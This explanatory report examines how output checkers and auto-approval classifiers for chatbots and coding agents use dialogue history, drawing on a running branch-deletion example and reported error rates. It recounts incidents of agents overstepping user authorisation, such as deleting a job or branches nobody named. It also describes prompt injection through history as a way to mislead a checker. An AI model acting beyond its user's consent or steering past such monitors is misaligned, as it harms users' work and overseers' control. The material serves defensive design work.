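# Giving an output checker safe access to dialogue history

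## What conversation state is and what an output checker does

An output checker is a program or model, separate from an AI assistant, that inspects what the assistant is about to say or do and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Companies use output checkers with chatbots to keep dangerous information from reaching users, and with coding agents (assistants that run commands on a computer) to stop damaging commands before they run.

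The right verdict often depends on what came earlier in the conversation. When a user types "proceed", only an earlier message shows what they are approving. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, found that in about half of 670 commercial chatbot conversations, the last prompt left out some part of the request that the user had stated earlier. But showing the checker the whole conversation creates a risk, because the conversation usually contains text written by outsiders, such as web pages and files that the assistant has opened. That text can confuse a checker, and an attacker can write it for that purpose. Safe access therefore means choosing which parts of the conversation to show the checker, and in what form.

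### How an application keeps a conversation going

A language model keeps no memory between calls and works only from the text in the current request. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous only because the application stores every message and sends the whole record to the model at each turn, with the new message at the end. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models must always send the full history, according to the company's guide *Using the Messages API*.

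Both companies can also store the conversation themselves. OpenAI can keep it as a lasting object, or link each response to the one before it. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, hold a conversation on its servers for a short time, so the developer sends only new content. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) as input again. Whoever stores it, the conversation history is a record in a database, and people other than the participants may be able to write to it, as Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) point out in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*.

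The dialogue history is the stored record of earlier turns: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. Conversation state is broader and covers everything earlier in the session that affects what the current message means or what the assistant does next, whether or not it is visible in the history. For example, some models reason privately before they answer, and OpenAI returns that reasoning in encrypted form for the application to send back on later turns. The reasoning can affect the next reply, but nobody can read it in the history. Conversation state also includes the files on a disk. If the assistant moved a folder an hour ago, "delete the folder" now refers to a different location.

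### Who writes each part of the history

What reaches the model at each turn is a mixture of texts by several authors.

| Part | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The developer of the application |
| User messages | The user, who may paste in other people's text |
| Assistant messages | Normally the model, though the application can insert its own |
| Tool calls (requests to run a command, a search and so on) | The model |
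| Tool results | The program that ran, whose output may repeat anyone's words |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever wrote the document |
| Summaries of old turns | Usually a model, condensing text by all of the above |

A model cannot run a program on the developer's machine. In the loop Anthropic describes, the model outputs a tool call, the application runs it and sends the output back as a tool result in a new request, and the model continues from there. If the call opens a file, the result is the file's text, which someone other than the user may have written. A single coding session can bring in text from dozens of people the user has never met.

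Each message in the history carries a role label, such as "system", "user" or "assistant", but the label doesn't reliably identify who wrote the message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Claude's interface, unlike some other companies', has no separate role for tools and puts tool results inside messages labeled "user". A checker that treated everything under that label as the user's own words would attribute a stranger's web page to the user. The "assistant" label is no more reliable, since Anthropic lets developers supply earlier assistant messages that Claude never wrote. A checker needs provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of text, and a role label is only a rough substitute.

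Summaries make it even harder to tell who wrote what. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in long sessions the application replaces old turns with something shorter, which Anthropic and OpenAI both call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which Claude writes a summary when the conversation nears a set length, and the interface then drops the messages before it. OpenAI instead produces an encrypted item, which it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If the user said "never touch the release branch" two hundred messages ago, a checker that works from the compacted history gets Claude's paraphrase of that limit with Anthropic's version and nothing it can read with OpenAI's, unless the application has kept the original messages elsewhere.

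### Where the checker sits

An output checker can review the assistant's reply before it reaches the user, or the assistant's proposed action before a computer carries it out.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a checker of the first sort in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built at Anthropic to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier screened users' messages. Another, the output checker, scored the reply as the model produced it, estimating at each token whether the complete reply would be harmful. The system cut the reply off once the score passed a threshold.

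Coding agents need the second sort. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked users to approve risky commands one at a time. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run by default in "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether to approve actions. Under the design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing inside the project folder need no check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions first go through a quick yes-or-no filter that is told to block when in doubt, and anything it flags goes to a slower pass that reasons about the case. After a block, the agent is told the reason and can look for a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or twenty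 in a session, bring in a human. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A second agent decides whether to allow requests to step outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the main agent may work freely.

These checkers differ in their view, the part or version of the history that each one receives. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues received only the reply, which makes it a stateless check. A check that also receives the latest user message is still stateless. A stateful check receives some form of the earlier conversation as well. Both coding checkers are stateful, but Anthropic's receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while OpenAI's reviewer typically also gets the assistant's visible messages and the relevant tool results. A sanitised history is one in which the designer has removed or rewritten text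 that could mislead or manipulate the checker, or replaced it with structured data.

### Three questions for a checker

How much history a checker needs depends on what it has to decide, and people call checkers with quite different jobs "guardrails".

The simplest job is to decide whether the content is prohibited. Most of the evidence is in the output, since working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asked for them. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* accordingly includes one service that scores text alone against categories such as violence or self-harm, and another that takes conversational content. History still matters sometimes, because a harmful reply can look innocent without the question that prompted it. This is one reason *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates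 the reply in its conversational context.

A checker may instead have to decide whether the reply answers the request. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* documents a product from Amazon's cloud business that does this. It scores a reply for relevance to a query, and the developer sets the score below which the system blocks the reply. If the query is "What is the capital of Japan?", then "The capital of UK is London" fails because it is irrelevant, even though it is true. The developer has to supply the query, but in a conversation the latest message may not make sense as a query on its own. If the user asks "What about the other one?", somebody has to work out from the history what "the other one" is before the checker can judge whether a reply is relevant. The product's default tier does not support conversational use, though a newer tier does.

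The hardest of these jobs is to decide whether the user authorised the action. The text of a command shows what it will do, but consent depends on what the user said, and almost all of that is in the history. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. One of the company's internal incidents shows that an action can pass the other two checks without being authorised. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command contained no prohibited content and was plainly a response to the request, but the user had not named that job, and it could have belonged to somebody else.

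### How a checker goes wrong

A checker's false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it lets through. Anthropic measured both for auto mode. The full system had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. Its false-negative rate was 17%, or about nine actions, on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The quick filter alone had a lower false-negative rate (6.6%) but a much higher false-positive rate (8.5%), as stricter checkers usually do.

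The two rates are shares of different things, so they can't be compared directly. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions, a checker with Anthropic's rates would let through 17 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones. Roughly five in six of its blocks would be mistakes, even though its false-positive rate is only about 0.4%.

The kind of danger in the test also matters. In a later study, Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%, a false-negative rate of 11%. The 52 actions in the earlier test were harder, presumably because the fault lay in the missing permission rather than in the command itself. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from that test, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged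 whether something the user had said authorised it. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, but the pattern in the misses points to the reading of history as the problem.

Attackers cause some errors deliberately through prompt injection, which is text that someone without authority places in a model's input and that the model follows as an instruction. The usual target is the assistant. For example, an attacker plants a command in a web page, and the assistant opens the page and follows the command. A checker that is itself a language model is another target. An injection path is a route by which such text reaches a model. Any part of the history that an outsider can write to becomes an injection path to the checker once the checker's view includes it.

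### The running example: three branches or all of them

This report uses one example throughout. A team keeps its software in a shared code repository, which contains the project's files and branches, separate lines of work where people try out changes. A user asks an assistant to tidy the repository. The assistant reads a file written by a third party, among others, then proposes to delete three branches, `login-fix`, `march-demo` and `css-test`. The user writes "proceed", and the assistant issues a deletion command. In version A the command covers those three branches, and in version B it covers every old branch in the repository. The checker must allow A and block B.

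This case resembles a real one in Anthropic's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Version B could happen because an overeager assistant took "tidy" as permission to delete more than it had proposed, because it built the wrong pattern, or because an injection in the third party's file steered it towards the larger deletion. The checker doesn't need to identify the cause, because it should block the command in every case.

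A check for prohibited content would pass both versions, since deleting branches is ordinary work. A relevance check against the original request would probably pass both too, because both are tidying. Only a check of whether the user authorised the deletion would separate them, and the last user message is the same word in each. A stateless check might rate B as riskier because it deletes more, but it would give B the same rating if the assistant had proposed deleting every old branch and the user had agreed.

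The checker needs both the list of three names in the assistant's proposal and the user's consent to it in the reply. A view limited to user messages and tool calls, like the one in Claude Code, would include the reply but not the proposal. A full transcript would include both, along with the third party's file.

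## Why a message such as "proceed" cannot be understood alone

The meaning of "proceed" in the repository example depends on the assistant's proposal. Other short messages depend on different parts of the conversation, so a view of the history that lets a checker interpret one kind of message may not be enough for another.

### Four kinds of short message

| Kind | Example | Where the missing content comes from |
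|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | "proceed", "yes" | The assistant's proposal or question |
| Continuation | "go on" | The work or text that the assistant left unfinished |
| Selection | "the second one" | A list of options, usually the assistant's |
| Correction | "use t-SNE instead" | An earlier request, usually the user's, and sometimes the assistant's attempt at it |

An acceptance such as "proceed" gives consent but doesn't specify the action. In the repository example, a checker cannot recover the three branch names from the user's own words. If the user had named the branches and written "delete these three branches, but check with me first", that instruction would specify the action, and "proceed" would only remove the requirement to check first.

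The meaning of a continuation such as "go on" depends on what the assistant was doing and how far it had got. If the assistant stopped after deleting one of the three branches, "go on" covers the other two, and the checker needs the earlier tool calls to know that. The meaning of a selection depends on a list and its order. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for references and then complained that the second one wasn't working. Only the chatbot's message shows which reference the user meant.

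Corrections are often easier to interpret, because the user's earlier messages may be enough. In the t-SNE example, also from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE, a rival method, instead. The model, GPT-5.2, could infer the new request from what the user had written. It did better without its own earlier code. When that code was in view, the model copied a UMAP setting that the t-SNE software does not accept.

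The wording alone doesn't always show which kind of message the user has sent. Fernández, Ginzburg and Lappin (2007), in *Classifying Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue*, give the example of "On the table". It is an answer after "Where did you leave it?", a correction after "Should I put it back on the shelf?", and the end of the other person's sentence after "I think I put it er...". After "I left it on the table", it either confirms or queries what the speaker heard, depending on intonation.

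Researchers who study coding agents face the same difficulty when they label users' messages. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts from almost 18,000 real coding sessions and used language models to label them. The labelling model received only the prompt when it classified the type of task requested, and it put 31.5% of prompts in the category "other". Some of these were presumably bare replies like "yes", though there are many other reasons a prompt could end up there. The model received the whole preceding conversation when it judged whether the user was pushing back against the agent's work. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, so a large share of messages in coding sessions react to something the agent did. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, has its labelling model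 judge a message by what the agent had just done as well as by what the person wrote, and "not from the tone alone".

### Why people leave so much out

People talk to assistants much as they talk to each other, and they save effort by leaving out what the other party already knows. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied pairs of people who had to agree on what they were referring to. They argue that the two try to minimise their joint effort. Speakers prefer to offer a simple phrase, and listeners prefer to accept it by letting the conversation move on. A user who read three branch names back to the assistant instead of saying "proceed" would be doing work that neither needs to understand the other.

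Fragments are common in speech. Fernández and colleagues found 1,299 of them in 14,315 sentences of British conversation, or 9%, and nearly half were plain acknowledgements such as "mhm" or "ok". They sorted the fragments into 15 classes and described how a listener gets from a fragment to a full meaning. Take the exchange "Who's making the decisions?" and "The fund manager." The question works like a function with a gap in it:

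λx. x is making the decisions

The answer "the fund manager" fills the gap in the question, which gives "the fund manager is making the decisions". A yes-or-no question has no such gap. It already contains a complete statement p, and the reply only chooses between p and not-p. In the repository example, p is "the assistant will delete `login-fix`, `march-demo` and `css-test`". If a checker receives "yes" without p, it has nothing to compare with the command, whereas "the fund manager" would at least identify somebody even without the question.

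Linguists disagree about how "yes" gets its meaning. *Response particles beyond answering* sets out Holmberg's account, in which "yes" is the spoken part of a full sentence. In answer to "Did you feed the dog?", it stands for "Yes, I fed the dog", with the rest left out by ellipsis, the omission of words that the context supplies. Krifka's *Propositional discourse referents and anaphora in dialogue* treats "yes" as an anaphor, a word that refers back to something already mentioned, as "she" refers back to "Mary". The disagreement hardly matters for a checker, because on both accounts the content of "yes" comes from the other speaker's sentence.

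Krifka's account points to a further problem. If A asks "Does Bill have a car?", B can reply "Yes. It is black", but "No. It is black" makes no sense. The "yes" makes the car available for "it" to refer to. Similarly, a user who has accepted the deletion of three branches can then write "and remove their backups too", where "their" refers to branches that only the assistant has named. A checker without the assistant's proposal would therefore also fail to understand this later request, even though it looks more complete than "proceed".

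*The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of link functional dependence, which means that an act's type makes its content depend on an earlier act. Answers, corrections, and acceptances or rejections of offers all have it. The *ISO 24617-2 Annotation Guidelines* (2015) give the example of an utterance that counts as an acceptance partly because it comes immediately after an offer. The same words elsewhere in the conversation could be a different act. A checker that finds "yes, do it" in the user's messages therefore needs to know what came just before it to tell whether the user consented to the current action.

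An acceptance also signals that the speaker believes they have understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of believing that they have understood it. That belief can be mistaken, and a user who skims a long proposal may type "proceed" without noticing the third branch. The checker can't detect that, but it can check that the assistant follows the proposal that was on the screen.

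Much of this work relies on the idea of common ground, the information that both parties treat as shared. In one well-known model, a speaker puts a claim "on the table", and it enters the common ground once the other person also commits to it. Krifka objects that people often just go along with a claim, by saying "okay" or nothing at all, without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that the model doesn't record who committed to what, which matters if somebody later takes a claim back. Both objections are about claims about the world, but they also apply to permissions, where the rule should be stricter. Letting a friend's remark pass in silence does no harm, but an assistant that proposes a deletion and gets a reply about something else has not received permission. A checker therefore needs to be able to tell a pending proposal from an accepted one.

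### How much of a request the last message leaves out

Tannenbaum, whose study of chatbot conversations the previous section mentioned, offers a way to measure how much of a request stays behind in earlier messages. He takes only the user's messages and looks for nine kinds of content: budget, location, use case, required attributes, time, alternatives, corrections, comparisons, and requests for explanation or evidence. D_t is the set of kinds that appear in message t. The cumulative request state, S_t, is every kind that has appeared so far:

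S_t = D_1 ∪ D_2 ∪ … ∪ D_t

For the last message, number T, he defines two further sets. One is the part of the request left in history, meaning the kinds that appeared earlier but not in the last message. The other is the part that the last message adds:

H_T = S_(T−1) \ D_T

A_T = D_T \ S_(T−1)

The backslash means "without". Tannenbaum's own three-message example, which he made up for illustration, works out like this:

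| t | User's message | D_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Help me choose a light laptop for travel." | use case, attribute | use case, attribute |
| 2 | "Under $900, with good Linux support." | budget, attribute | use case, attribute, budget |
| 3 | "Not that one. Which is better?" | correction, comparison | use case, attribute, budget, correction, comparison |

Here H_3 is {use case, attribute, budget} and A_3 is {correction, comparison}, so the last message contains two of the five kinds. Anyone who judged a reply without seeing the first two messages could approve a heavy $2,000 laptop.

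Tannenbaum applied the measure to two collections. One contains 670 English conversations from a private commercial source, which he split into a first batch of 302 and a second of 368 to see whether the results would repeat. The other contains 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,389 participants from many countries talked to various models. He had set the rules for detecting each kind of content in an earlier study, so he could not adjust them to get a particular result in this one.

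In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, the last message left out at least one kind of requirement that the user had stated earlier (H_T was not empty). These shares are of all conversations, including many in which the rules detected nothing. Where the rules did detect something, the last message contained every kind they detected only about 26% of the time in both collections. The last message also added something new in 17.9% of the commercial conversations and 19.3% of the PRISM ones, so a checker can't work from the earlier messages alone either.

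The last user message left something out much more often in longer conversations. With two user messages, this happened in 36.5% of commercial conversations and 26.3% of PRISM ones. With five or more, the figures were 72.2% and 71.0%. Length itself may not be the cause, since people who have long conversations may have more complicated requests to begin with. But a designer can still use the figures to estimate how often the last message will be incomplete in long sessions.

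The numbers are rough because the rules match explicit words such as "budget", "nearby" or "weekend", so they will miss some requirements and produce false matches. They also don't account for whether a missing requirement still applies, so if a user has given up on the $900 limit and doesn't repeat it, the measure still counts it as left behind. Because the categories are broad, a last message in the laptop example that asked again for a light machine would count as covering "attribute", even though it left out Linux support.

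Tannenbaum may have a commercial interest in the finding, because he works for Aiso, an AI-search company, and the paper argues that people who measure AI search should look at whole sessions. The private conversations are also not a random sample of chatbot use. The PRISM results lessen both concerns, since the data are public and the figures are close to the commercial ones.

For a checker of actions, the measure's most important limit is that it excludes everything the assistant wrote. In the laptop example, "that one" must be a machine that the assistant had recommended, but no set in Tannenbaum's scheme contains it. In the repository example, "tidy the repository" and "proceed" probably match none of the nine kinds, so H_T would be empty and nothing would count as missing, even though the whole content of the approval is missing. The 50% figure therefore measures how often users leave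 their own earlier requirements unstated. It omits the messages that matter most for consent, those that depend on the assistant's words.

### How much history a model needs to answer well

Tannenbaum did not test whether the missing history changes the replies that models give. Huang and colleagues did. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds each, covering subjects from coding to creative writing, and had four models answer the user's later messages with five versions of the history:

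- the full conversation
- the user's messages only, with a placeholder where each reply had been
- only the last exchange between user and assistant
- the user's messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary
- no history at all

Three open models and GPT-5.2 generated the replies. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a reduced history with the one based on the full history, and judged which was better and which stayed closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 and on topic in 75.

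| History given to the model | Models that matched full history on quality | Models that matched it on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Matched" is a generous standard here because it includes cases where full history did clearly better, if the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most ten percentage points. Even so, models evidently need much less history than applications usually give them. The shorter versions used roughly an eighth of the text, and summaries often produced better replies than the full record.

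Part of the explanation is that many messages don't depend on history. Of the users' later messages, 36.4% were new requests that made sense alone, such as a question about Python in the middle of a chat. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without concrete feedback, as in "Reflect on your response". In a separate set of labels for 150 conversations, made by a different model, about 40% of messages referred to nothing earlier than the previous exchange. Because the models differed, the 40% and the 36.4% should not be added.

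Old replies can also cause errors. Huang and colleagues found that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14%, repeated a mistake from an earlier reply or stuck to an old task after the user had moved on. They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran the three most common kinds of case. None of the errors recurred, which suggests that the content of the old replies caused them rather than their length.

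The study measures how well models answer, not how well checkers judge, so it doesn't show that a checker can also manage with little history. A model that has lost its earlier code can write new code from the user's description, and any version that works will satisfy the user. A checker needs the assistant's original proposal, because the user agreed to one particular list of branches. The study also used chatbot conversations, where the user can try again after a poor guess, whereas a wrongly approved deletion may be permanent.

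In the main comparison, the judge read the whole conversation. In a side experiment closer to the checker's situation, the judge saw only the user's messages, and it often rated replies written without the assistant's history about as highly as replies written with it. So the verdict depended partly on how much of the conversation the judge saw. This doesn't settle which view was better. The judge may have missed real faults when it saw only the user's messages, or it may have favoured replies that resembled the earlier conversation when it saw everything.

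It also seems hard to predict which messages need the assistant's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from features such as the topic and length of the conversation. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it catches with how often its detections are correct, was only 0.61 out of 1. Used cautiously, the classifier preserved over 99% of the performance of full history with 87% of the text, a modest reduction. A checker would have less room for error than a chatbot.

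*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) followed up with tasks that have correct answers, so that scoring didn't rely on a model's opinion of quality. A simulated user gave five models a task piece by piece over several messages. The researchers then reran each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but there were large changes in both directions. On pass/fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Results improved on tasks that required the model to call functions and got worse on coding tasks.

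Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, since repeated runs of the same conversation did not always give the same result. But the harm is still striking because the simulated user's messages contained the complete instructions, so in principle the model did not need the deleted replies. A user who types "proceed" has not given complete instructions, and deleting the assistant's replies from that conversation removes information that exists nowhere else.

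Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, 57.6% of the replies in a conversation made no difference, 31.5% hurt the result and 10.8% helped. Whether removing a reply helped had almost nothing to do with how close it was to the end. Keeping only the most recent messages is therefore not a safe general rule, even though an approval usually comes right after the proposal.

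### State that the transcript does not show

Conversation state includes more than the stored history, so even a checker with the whole transcript may lack something the current message depends on.

Hidden reasoning is the best-known case. Huang and colleagues could show their judge the private reasoning of the three open models but not of GPT-5.2, which does not expose it. Baumann and colleagues have reasoning records for only about 6,600 of their nearly 18,000 coding sessions. This loss matters less than it sounds for a checker that has to decide whether the user authorised an action. If the assistant privately planned to delete every old branch but told the user about three, the user approved only those three. The hidden reasoning might explain why the assistant overstepped, but it can't widen what the user agreed to, because the user never saw it.

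Removing text is more serious. Besides compacting early turns, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex clear or shorten old tool results, and in some cases let the user wipe the history by hand. Suppose the assistant had listed the repository's branches and then asked "Shall I delete the stale ones?" The proposal would then depend on the earlier tool result with the list. If the application has cleared that result, a checker can have both the proposal and the user's "yes" and still not know which branches they cover.

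Memory raises the opposite problem, because it brings in material from outside the session. Some agents keep files of facts and standing instructions for use in later sessions. A user might write "clean up the way we did last time", and the only account of last time may be in such a file. A checker limited to the current session would find no basis for the action. Even with the file, it would still need a record of who wrote the entry, since an assistant's note that "the user likes old branches deleted" is not an instruction from the user.

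Work can also move to another transcript. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the main agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and reports back. The logs include the subagent's conversation only where the software supports it. If the main agent passes the branch deletion to a subagent, the user's "proceed" is in one transcript and the deletion command is in the other. A checker attached to the subagent may have access only to the main agent's instruction, which is that agent's account of what the user wanted.

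## What a checker gets wrong when it sees only the latest turn

A stateless checker has to give the same verdict for the same message and output, even when one user agreed to the action earlier and another didn't. This limits its accuracy, and a better model or more training data can't remove the limit, because the checker's input doesn't include the earlier agreement.

### One input, two correct verdicts

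The correct verdict depends on the earlier conversation h, the latest user message u and the assistant's output y, but a stateless check receives only u and y.

As an invented example, take 1,000 sessions in which a user types "proceed" and the assistant then issues the same deletion command. In 980 sessions the command matches what the assistant had proposed. In the other 20 it deletes something the user never agreed to. The checker receives identical input in all 1,000, so it makes 20 mistakes if it allows the command and 980 if it blocks it. Write p for the share of sessions in which the output is unacceptable, here 2%. Always allowing gives an error rate of p and always blocking gives 1 − p, so the lowest error rate that any stateless check can reach on this pair is

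min(p, 1 − p)

A checker can't lower its error rate by guessing. If it blocks a random share q of the sessions, its error rate is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is never lower than the better of always allowing (p) and always blocking (1 − p). For a whole workload, the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

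The limit hardly matters for a pair whose p is close to 0 or 1, such as a request for nerve-agent instructions and a reply that gives them. At p = 50%, a stateless check can do no better than a coin toss. A missing requirement causes an error only if it would have changed the verdict, so Tannenbaum's finding that about half of last messages leave out an earlier requirement doesn't mean that a stateless check would be wrong half the time.

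In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say that stateless checks assume the Markov property, which here means that the current turn contains enough information to judge safety. They work for Highflame, which sells AI security tools, and focus mainly on attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define that kind of conversation formally. Let g be a risk score that a checker computes from one turn alone, and τ the score at which it blocks. A conversation accumulates risk, in their sense, if three things are true:

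- the conversation as a whole violates the policy
- every turn scores below τ on g
- some other score G, which also takes account of earlier turns, reaches its own blocking threshold θ

In one of their examples, a user asks for harmless facts about a person, one at a time, until the answers together identify that person. Whether a conversation meets this definition depends partly on the checker, since a lower τ might catch it but cause more false alarms. The limit of min(p, 1 − p) is stricter because it applies to every stateless check at every threshold.

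### When blocking is worth the cost

An error rate counts a deleted project and a needless interruption as equally bad. To separate them, let C_miss be the cost of letting an unacceptable output through and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Allowing the output then costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_block. The checker should block if

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

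which is the same as

C_miss / C_block > (1 − p) / p

At p = 2%, the right-hand side is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, so the checker should block only if a miss does more than 49 times as much harm as a wrong block.

| Share of unacceptable outputs (p) | Block only if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 wrong block |
| 20% | 4 wrong blocks |
| 10% | 9 wrong blocks |
| 2% | 49 wrong blocks |
| 0.1% | 999 wrong blocks |

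In the repository example, versions A and B contain different commands, so a stateless checker can treat them differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the command to delete three branches is unacceptable in 2% of the sessions where it follows "proceed", and the command to delete every old branch is unacceptable in 20%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the checker should allow the first command and block the second. Those happen to be the right verdicts for A and B. But the checker would also block the large deletion in the 80% of sessions where the user had agreed to it, and allow the small one in the 2% where the user had agreed to something else.

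The relative harm of a miss and a wrong block can also change the verdicts. If the team keeps a second copy of its branches, a miss might do only three times as much harm as a wrong block, and the checker should then allow version B. If the branches hold the only copy of a month's work, a miss might do 60 times as much harm, and the checker should then block version A. Neither change depends on what this user agreed to, because a stateless check can only apply an average over other people's conversations.

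The checker can also escalate the case to a person, who can look at the history. If asking carries a loss of C_ask and the person always answers correctly, escalation has the lowest expected loss when C_ask is below both p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_block. At p = 2%, with a miss 20 times as bad as a wrong block, asking has to be less than 0.4 times as bad as a wrong block. It is optimistic to assume the person always answers correctly, since users of Claude Code approved nearly all the prompts they saw.

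### Signal and noise in the history

Signal is the part of the history that can change the correct verdict, and the rest is noise. More exactly, a shortened history s(h) keeps all the signal if the output is as likely to be unacceptable given s(h), u and y as it is given h, u and y. In the repository example, s(h) could be just the three branch names in the proposal and the fact that "proceed" replied to that proposal.

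What counts as signal depends on the checker's job. The third party's file is noise when the checker is deciding whether the user authorised the deletion, because the file's author can't give permission for the user. If the checker were instead judging whether the assistant had summarised the file accurately, the file would be most of the signal.

A partial view of the history can be useful even when it can't reduce the number of errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions with 20 bad commands, suppose that missing a bad command does as much harm as 20 wrong blocks. Without any history, the checker should allow everything, which does as much harm as 400 wrong blocks. Now suppose the checker can see whether the assistant's proposal named the branches. It did in 900 sessions, and none of those commands is bad. It didn't in the other 100, and 20 of those commands are bad. Blocking all 100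 stops every bad command and wrongly blocks only 80 good ones. The checker now makes 80 errors instead of 20, but they do a fifth of the harm. With the full signal, it would make no errors.

More history can make a real model do worse, because it can't ignore everything irrelevant as an ideal checker could. The four language models that Albrethsen and colleagues tested on both the whole conversation and its last five turns did no better with the whole conversation.

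### Why rare failures make false alarms important

Unacceptable outputs are rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones. The earlier calculation with Anthropic's error rates for auto mode showed this for a single checker. We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much a better view of the history might help.

Suppose that an assistant produces 10,000 replies, of which 10 are bad. One checker has a recall of 60%, meaning that it catches 60% of the bad replies, and a false-positive rate of 5%. A second has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. All these numbers are invented. Precision is the share of blocked replies that really are bad:

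precision = bad replies blocked / all replies blocked

| | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies blocked | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good replies blocked | about 500 of 9,990 | about 50 of 9,990 |
| Precision | 6 / 506, or 1.2% | 8 / 58, or 14% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate. Raising only the first checker's recall, to 80%, would lift its precision to just 1.6%. Cutting its false-positive rate to 0.5% while leaving recall at 60% would lift precision to about 11%.

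Precision also determines how bad a miss must be for a checker's blocks to be worth making. Among the replies that the first checker blocks, p is 1.2%, so blocking them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 83 times as bad as a wrong block. For the second checker, a miss has to be only about 6 times as bad.

Published precision figures usually come from tests with a much higher share of bad cases than a real product would see. Albrethsen and colleagues report 86% precision and 83% recall for their stateful checker, on a test with 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800, or 3.5%. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 2%.

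### A direct test of current turn against history

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) ran the same detector with and without earlier messages. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce something it should refuse. Their detector converts text into a point in a mathematical space and classifies it as harmful if the point is closer to typical harmful examples than to typical harmless ones.

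The test set contained 896 conversations, 568 harmful and 328 harmless. The detector scored each user message alone in one condition and together with all the user's earlier messages in the other. It never saw the assistant's replies. A conversation counted as blocked if the detector flagged it at any turn, which makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations. A checker that flagged 5% of harmless messages at random would block about 34% of harmless conversations with eight messages.

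| What the detector saw | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 168 of 328 (51.22%) | 36 of 568 (6.34%) |
| All user messages so far | 72 of 328 (21.95%) | 24 of 568 (4.23%) |

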